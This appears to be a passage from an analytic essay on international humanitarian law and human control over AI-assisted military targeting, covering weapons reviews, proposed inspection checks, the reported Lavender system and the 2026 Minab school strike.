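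Soldiers have long used informants of unknown reliability, and the law does not forbid it, but attackers are expected to give such information less weight and seek confirmation. There is some case for treating an untested detector the same way. However, an officer can ask an informant how he knows something, and a detector may produce a thousand reports a day, far more than one informant usually would. Testing a detector on recorded local images may take only hours. If the staff had time for such a test and skipped it, they would struggle to claim that they had done everything feasible to verify targets identified mainly from the detector's reports.

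The opposing argument is that Article 57 governs particular attacks, while testing usually happens months earlier and under other officials. A commander may also reasonably assume that the software on an official system works. That assumption could excuse the commander but not the state that supplied the software. If commanders struck whatever an unreliable detector reported, the attacks might also be indiscriminate, a term that includes attacks not directed at a specific military objective. Courts have not settled how these rules apply to detection software.

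### Whether software that only advises needs a weapons review

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Protocol does not define these terms. A narrow reading of them excludes an advisory detector, because it injures nobody and works more like binoculars or a map. Requiring a review of everything that informs an attack would extend the duty even to weather forecasts.

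The broader reading relies on the phrase "means or method", which would add little if it covered only weapons. A detector can influence which vehicles a force attacks more than the choice of bomb does. A review of the bomb alone would cover its blast and accuracy but not whether the software might confuse buses with troop carriers.

State practice is limited and divided, and only a small minority of the Protocol's members have published their review procedures. A 2005 Australian defence instruction included "targeting devices" in its definition of a weapon, which could cover a detector. The US Air Force has defined weapons as devices designed to kill, injure or disable people or to damage property, and has excluded launch platforms such as aircraft. Software that draws boxes for analysts fits that definition poorly. A detector built into a weapon's sights is easier to include, and Directive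 3000.09 does include it.

Under the present wording, a state can plausibly decide that software that only cues analysts does not require a review. The case for a review becomes strong when staff nominate targets from the software's output without checking the image. A sensible review would then be limited to the same version, use and conditions as the release for fielding. It would also need a rule for updates, because a single approval at purchase could soon apply to a model no longer in use.

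## Judging whether a human controls the decision

A weapons review happens long before a strike, so it can't show whether the officer who approves a particular target has judged it or just accepted what the screen showed. The Pentagon usually offers the assurance that a human makes the decision, but in some of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 a human confirmed the software's mistake, and few people would call that control. Campaigners, philosophers and governments have made different proposals for what else control requires, and an inspector could turn parts of them into checks.

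### What the main accounts require

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It wanted international law to require such control over each attack. The group said the operator should know the target area, why the system suggested a particular object and what the weapon will do there. A person should have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack should be accountable for the result. In a 2016 paper, the group added that pressing "fire" whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not control in any substantive sense.

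The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a fuller theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their first condition, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to its designers' and users' moral reasons and to the relevant facts in its environment. Suppose a commander would call off an attack on a building if children were inside. If the attack goes ahead with children inside because nothing in the process could have revealed them, the commander's reasons did not govern the outcome, even though the commander signed the order.

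Their other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. An officer who never learned that the detector confuses buses with troop carriers does not meet this condition by signing a form. If an officer knowingly uses a careless procedure, the process can meet this condition but fail the other, because the officer can be held responsible but the procedure still doesn't respond to the reasons that should have stopped the strike.

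The United States prefers the wording of Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, its delegation argued that judgement and control are different. An operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise little judgement, approving each recommended strike by reflex. A commander who fires a homing missile can't steer it but may have chosen the target with great care. The delegation also argued that the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the setting. That is reasonable, but an inspector can't find that an officer fell below the appropriate level unless somebody has specified what that level is in the given setting.

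The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that decision-support systems could help commanders obey the law and reduce the danger to civilians by analysing more information faster, but warns that the same analysis could also lead to wrong decisions and unlawful attacks. It says these systems may support the people who make legal judgements about an attack but must not replace them.

### Whether the demand is too vague or trusts people too much

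Many critics find "meaningful human control" too vague to apply. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof observed in 2016 that governments had agreed on the phrase much more readily than on its meaning. Merel Ekelhof, who studied how air forces plan strikes, pointed out in 2019 that a pilot who drops a guided bomb on planned coordinates often can't assess the target at all. Planners, lawyers and commanders share the decision beforehand. If control required one person to know everything about a strike, much ordinary bombing wouldn't meet the requirement either.

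One reply is that the law of war already relies on general terms such as "feasible", and people work out what they mean by applying them to cases. Ekelhof's point is useful to an inspector because it means the inspector needs to examine the whole chain, not just the last person in it. But sharing a decision among many people does not guarantee that any of them has checked it. The commander may rely on the planner, the planner on the analyst, and the analyst on a ten-year-old database entry.

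Another objection to the demand is that human judgement is an unreliable safeguard, because people get tired, frightened and angry. The crew of the *Vincennes* overrode a correct identification. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might treat civilians better than soldiers do, partly because a machine does not need to fire first to protect itself.

However, someone can favour human control without believing that people are accurate. The person is there to notice reasons that the software misses, to stop the attack, and to take responsibility for it. A reviewer who never catches an error only takes responsibility. The objection is therefore a good reason to measure the reviewers' mistakes as well as the detector's.

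### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions need consensus, so a single country can block them. A draft discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term campaigners use.

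The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil and six other countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026). Activists blamed both Russia and the United States for the weak result. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, but his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant achievement".

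Even a strong treaty might not cover an advisory detector, because the talks concern weapons that can attack without human control. Software that reports to an analyst leaves the decision, at least formally, to a person. A military could comply with a rule against fully autonomous attacks by having an officer approve each strike after a few seconds' thought.

### Seven checks an inspector could make

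An inspector can't observe a person's judgement directly, but can examine whether the person had what they needed to exercise it. The checks below would suit a military inspector general or an auditor working for a legislature.

| Check | What the inspector examines | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Known error rate | Test results for this version, place and type of target | No figure, or an average from somewhere else |
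| Underlying evidence | Whether the approver can open the source image or report and see its date | The approver sees only a label or a score |
| Independent source | Where each supporting report originally came from | Two reports lead back to one record |
| Enough time | Logged minutes per decision | Less time than analysts needed in tests to catch errors |
| Power to refuse | What happened to people who refused, and whether commanders set quotas | A refusal needs a senior officer's consent, but an approval does not |
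| Recorded reason | A sentence, written before the strike, on what the approver saw | The same wording on hundreds of approvals |
| Refusal rate | Refusals compared with the known error rate | Far fewer refusals than errors |

Review time is the easiest factor to calculate. If ten analysts work a 12-hour shift and receive 600 recommendations, they have 12 minutes for each recommendation. That may be plenty for a tank in open desert but far too little for a building in a town. The inspector therefore needs test results showing how long analysts using the software take to find a planted mistake.

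The refusal rate is the hardest check to fake if the inspector also knows the error rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers refuse only 10. Even if every refusal was correct, they approved 90 wrong recommendations. A high refusal rate proves less, because reviewers could refuse 100 correct recommendations and approve all 100 wrong ones. To check whether reviewers refused the right ones, the inspector would need to examine a random sample of both approvals and refusals, or add known errors in an exercise.

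A unit could pass all seven checks and still strike the wrong building. But if it fails several, the approval is very weak evidence that anyone assessed the target.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli army's Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The army approved wide use of the system after staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. According to Abraham's sources, reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male, and did not have to look at the raw intelligence behind the rating.

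If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, one reviewer could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Confirming a person's sex might have caught a woman on the list, but it would have missed every man the system wrongly marked.

On this account, commanders knew an error rate, and a random sample was a sound way to estimate it. But affiliation with Hamas does not by itself make a person a lawful target, since the organisation also ran Gaza's civil administration. Abraham's sources said that the length of the list depended on the minimum score at which the army counted someone as an operative. An error rate of 10% at one minimum score might therefore be 20% at a lower one.

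The reported procedure would clearly fail the checks on evidence and time. It would also fail the check for an independent source, because confirming that a target is male is almost no evidence of membership. One source said officers treated the output much like an order, which raises doubts about their power to refuse, and nobody has published how often they refused.

The Israeli military rejected the account and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definitions. If so, reviewers had access to the evidence and the procedure might pass most of the checks. Logs of which files each reviewer opened, and for how long, could resolve much of this dispute, but the military has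 not published any.

### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, was a fixed building, so staff had years to check it. It had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, while images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A playground and sports markings had also been visible for years, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation.

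The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The database still listed the site as a Guard facility when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026.

In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen reported for CNN in July that senior commanders bypassed alerts warning that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

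AI's role is less clear. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that officials have said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets in the campaign and help choose weapons for them. In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing blamed human analysts for missing the changes or failing to record them. Bloomberg later reported a larger role for the software. According to a summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the Pentagon's review said that Maven had included the site among its recommendations for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted those recommendations too much.

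The two accounts are compatible. People did not correct the record, and the software may then have passed it on with a recommendation that made it look recently checked. Albergotti's conclusion that the early blame on AI "turned out to be wrong" now seems too strong, but Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike. Both accounts depend on anonymous sources. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the inquiry.

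No published evidence shows that an image detector mistook the school for a military building. If the reporting is right, the error was in a database entry, so a perfect score on every detector test would not have prevented the strike. Software that compares old and new images might have helped. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who noticed an anomaly in the last day or two would normally have requested such a comparison, but nobody has established whether they did.

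| Check | What is publicly known about Minab |
|---|---|
| Known error rate | Alerts marked the intelligence as out of date, but nobody has published how many records were wrong |
| Underlying evidence | Images showed the fence and playground, but the analyst's note was in a separate tool |
| Independent source | Maven's recommendation apparently repeated the database entry |
| Enough time | List work that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes |
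| Power to refuse | Unknown; senior commanders had reportedly bypassed the alerts |
| Recorded reason | Unknown; Central Command has restricted access to the interviews |
| Refusal rate | Unpublished |

Time pressure is a weak excuse when the target is a building, because a building can't move and nobody had updated its record in the years before the strike. Commanders could answer that they wanted to hit many sites at once, before Iran could move its forces or prepare, but that may only explain why they struck on the first day. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts.

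Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions, tracking and tracing, give different results here. Military experts told Albergotti that staff would have removed the site from the target list if they had identified it as a school. The process did not meet the tracking condition, because it failed to respond to a reason that its own members accepted. If CNN's sources are right, it did meet the tracing condition, because identifiable commanders knew that the intelligence was old and chose to proceed.

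### The deaths, the legal findings and the inquiry

The number of people killed is still disputed. AP reported in September that there was no final count (*UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). Shalev (2026) gives the figure from Minab's prosecutor in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organisation, gives the highest minimum death toll.

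| Who gave the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 schoolchildren |
| Iranian state media, according to AP | 168, most of them children |
| Iranian state media, according to CNN | 168 children and 14 adults |
| International Commission of Jurists | At least 175 |

The two versions of the state media figure suggest that some reports have confused the number of children killed with the total death toll. By every count, most of the dead were children.

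The fact-finding mission, a panel of independent experts created by the UN Human Rights Council, reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the base next door. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission as calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". The mission concluded that the United States had acted wilfully, in the sense of recklessly. Recklessness covers planners who deliberately target a building they believe is military while ignoring a serious risk that they are wrong.

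Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it for attacks on civilians, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission's report is not legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and a spokeswoman said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

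The strike may have been unlawful even if nobody committed a crime. Lawfare points out that a mistake in choosing the target does not excuse a failure to take precautions, such as keeping lists of protected sites up to date. Amnesty International USA considers the attack a serious breach of humanitarian law whether or not the military knew about the school. The host blog's introduction to Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) mentions questions about why Iran would put a school beside a military facility. Under the law, defenders should keep civilians away from military objectives where feasible, but their failure to do so does not release the attacker from the duty to verify the target.

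The Pentagon's findings could answer many of these questions. An investigating officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and the command has held it since. By early July, nobody had ordered the damage assessment's third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. An American official told him that the investigation was meant to replace that stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. That might explain a delay, but not why commanders still carrying out strikes could not see what investigators had learned from the interviews. In October, Bloomberg reported that officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections, and as of 23 October the Pentagon had announced no release date.

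### Changes to the software, the doctrine and the debate in Congress

Central Command has changed its procedures since the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

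These changes address the reported causes, since even a list of local businesses had included the school. Their main weakness is that Maven cannot correct the official databases. If an analyst resolves an inconsistency on screen but nobody changes the original record, the old label may return in the next target list. Another alert will also help little if commanders can bypass it as easily as they reportedly bypassed the earlier ones. An inspector should ask how often staff dismiss the new warnings and what reasons they record.

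The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, which relies on Bloomberg's account of internal documents. The approval came in the same month as the Minab investigator's report, and it is not publicly known whether the people who revised the doctrine had seen his findings. Doctrine guides how staff work but does not change their legal duties. It matters a great deal whether staff may count a software recommendation as one of the checks on a target, or only as a reason to begin checking.

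Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The Minab case supports their concern, although the bypassed alerts suggest that more time alone might not have saved the school. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would help by requiring systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. Inspectors would also need a record of what the approver did with that information.

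### Whether well-tested machines would protect civilians better

Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which have terrible accidents but, he argues, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. On this view, Minab supports more automation. Thousands of people compiling target lists failed to act on a fence, a playground and a public business listing. Software could have checked all three for every target, and fatigue would not have affected it.

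This argument may well be right for narrow tasks. But the comparison between human and automated drivers relies on counts of crashes per mile, and no military has published equivalent figures for strikes. Shabibi found no sign that early versions of Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, although the rules for strikes changed at the same time and today's models are very different. Supporters of automation have as much reason to want the Minab report published as critics of automation do.

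A lower error rate could also lead to more deaths if the number of strikes grows. If analysts working by hand approve 200 targets a day and 4% are wrong, they make 8 mistakes. If software halves the error rate but raises the total to 1,000 targets, 20 are wrong. Albergotti acknowledges this danger. Software can also repeat one mistake everywhere. A model that mistakes a walled courtyard for a barracks may do so in every town, whereas fifty analysts will probably misread different buildings. Once developers find the model's fault, however, they can correct it everywhere at once.

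Software could be allowed to delay a strike but not to approve one. Suppose a list contains 1,000 fixed targets, and 10 of them have become schools, clinics or homes since they were recorded. If software flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, staff must recheck 9 civilian sites and about 50 military ones. At an hour each, ten analysts could finish in six hours, and one civilian site would remain on the list instead of ten. A false alarm takes an hour to check, so the staff can set a low threshold for flagging. They would also need a rule that keeps every flagged target off the list until a named person has examined recent evidence and recorded why striking it is lawful.
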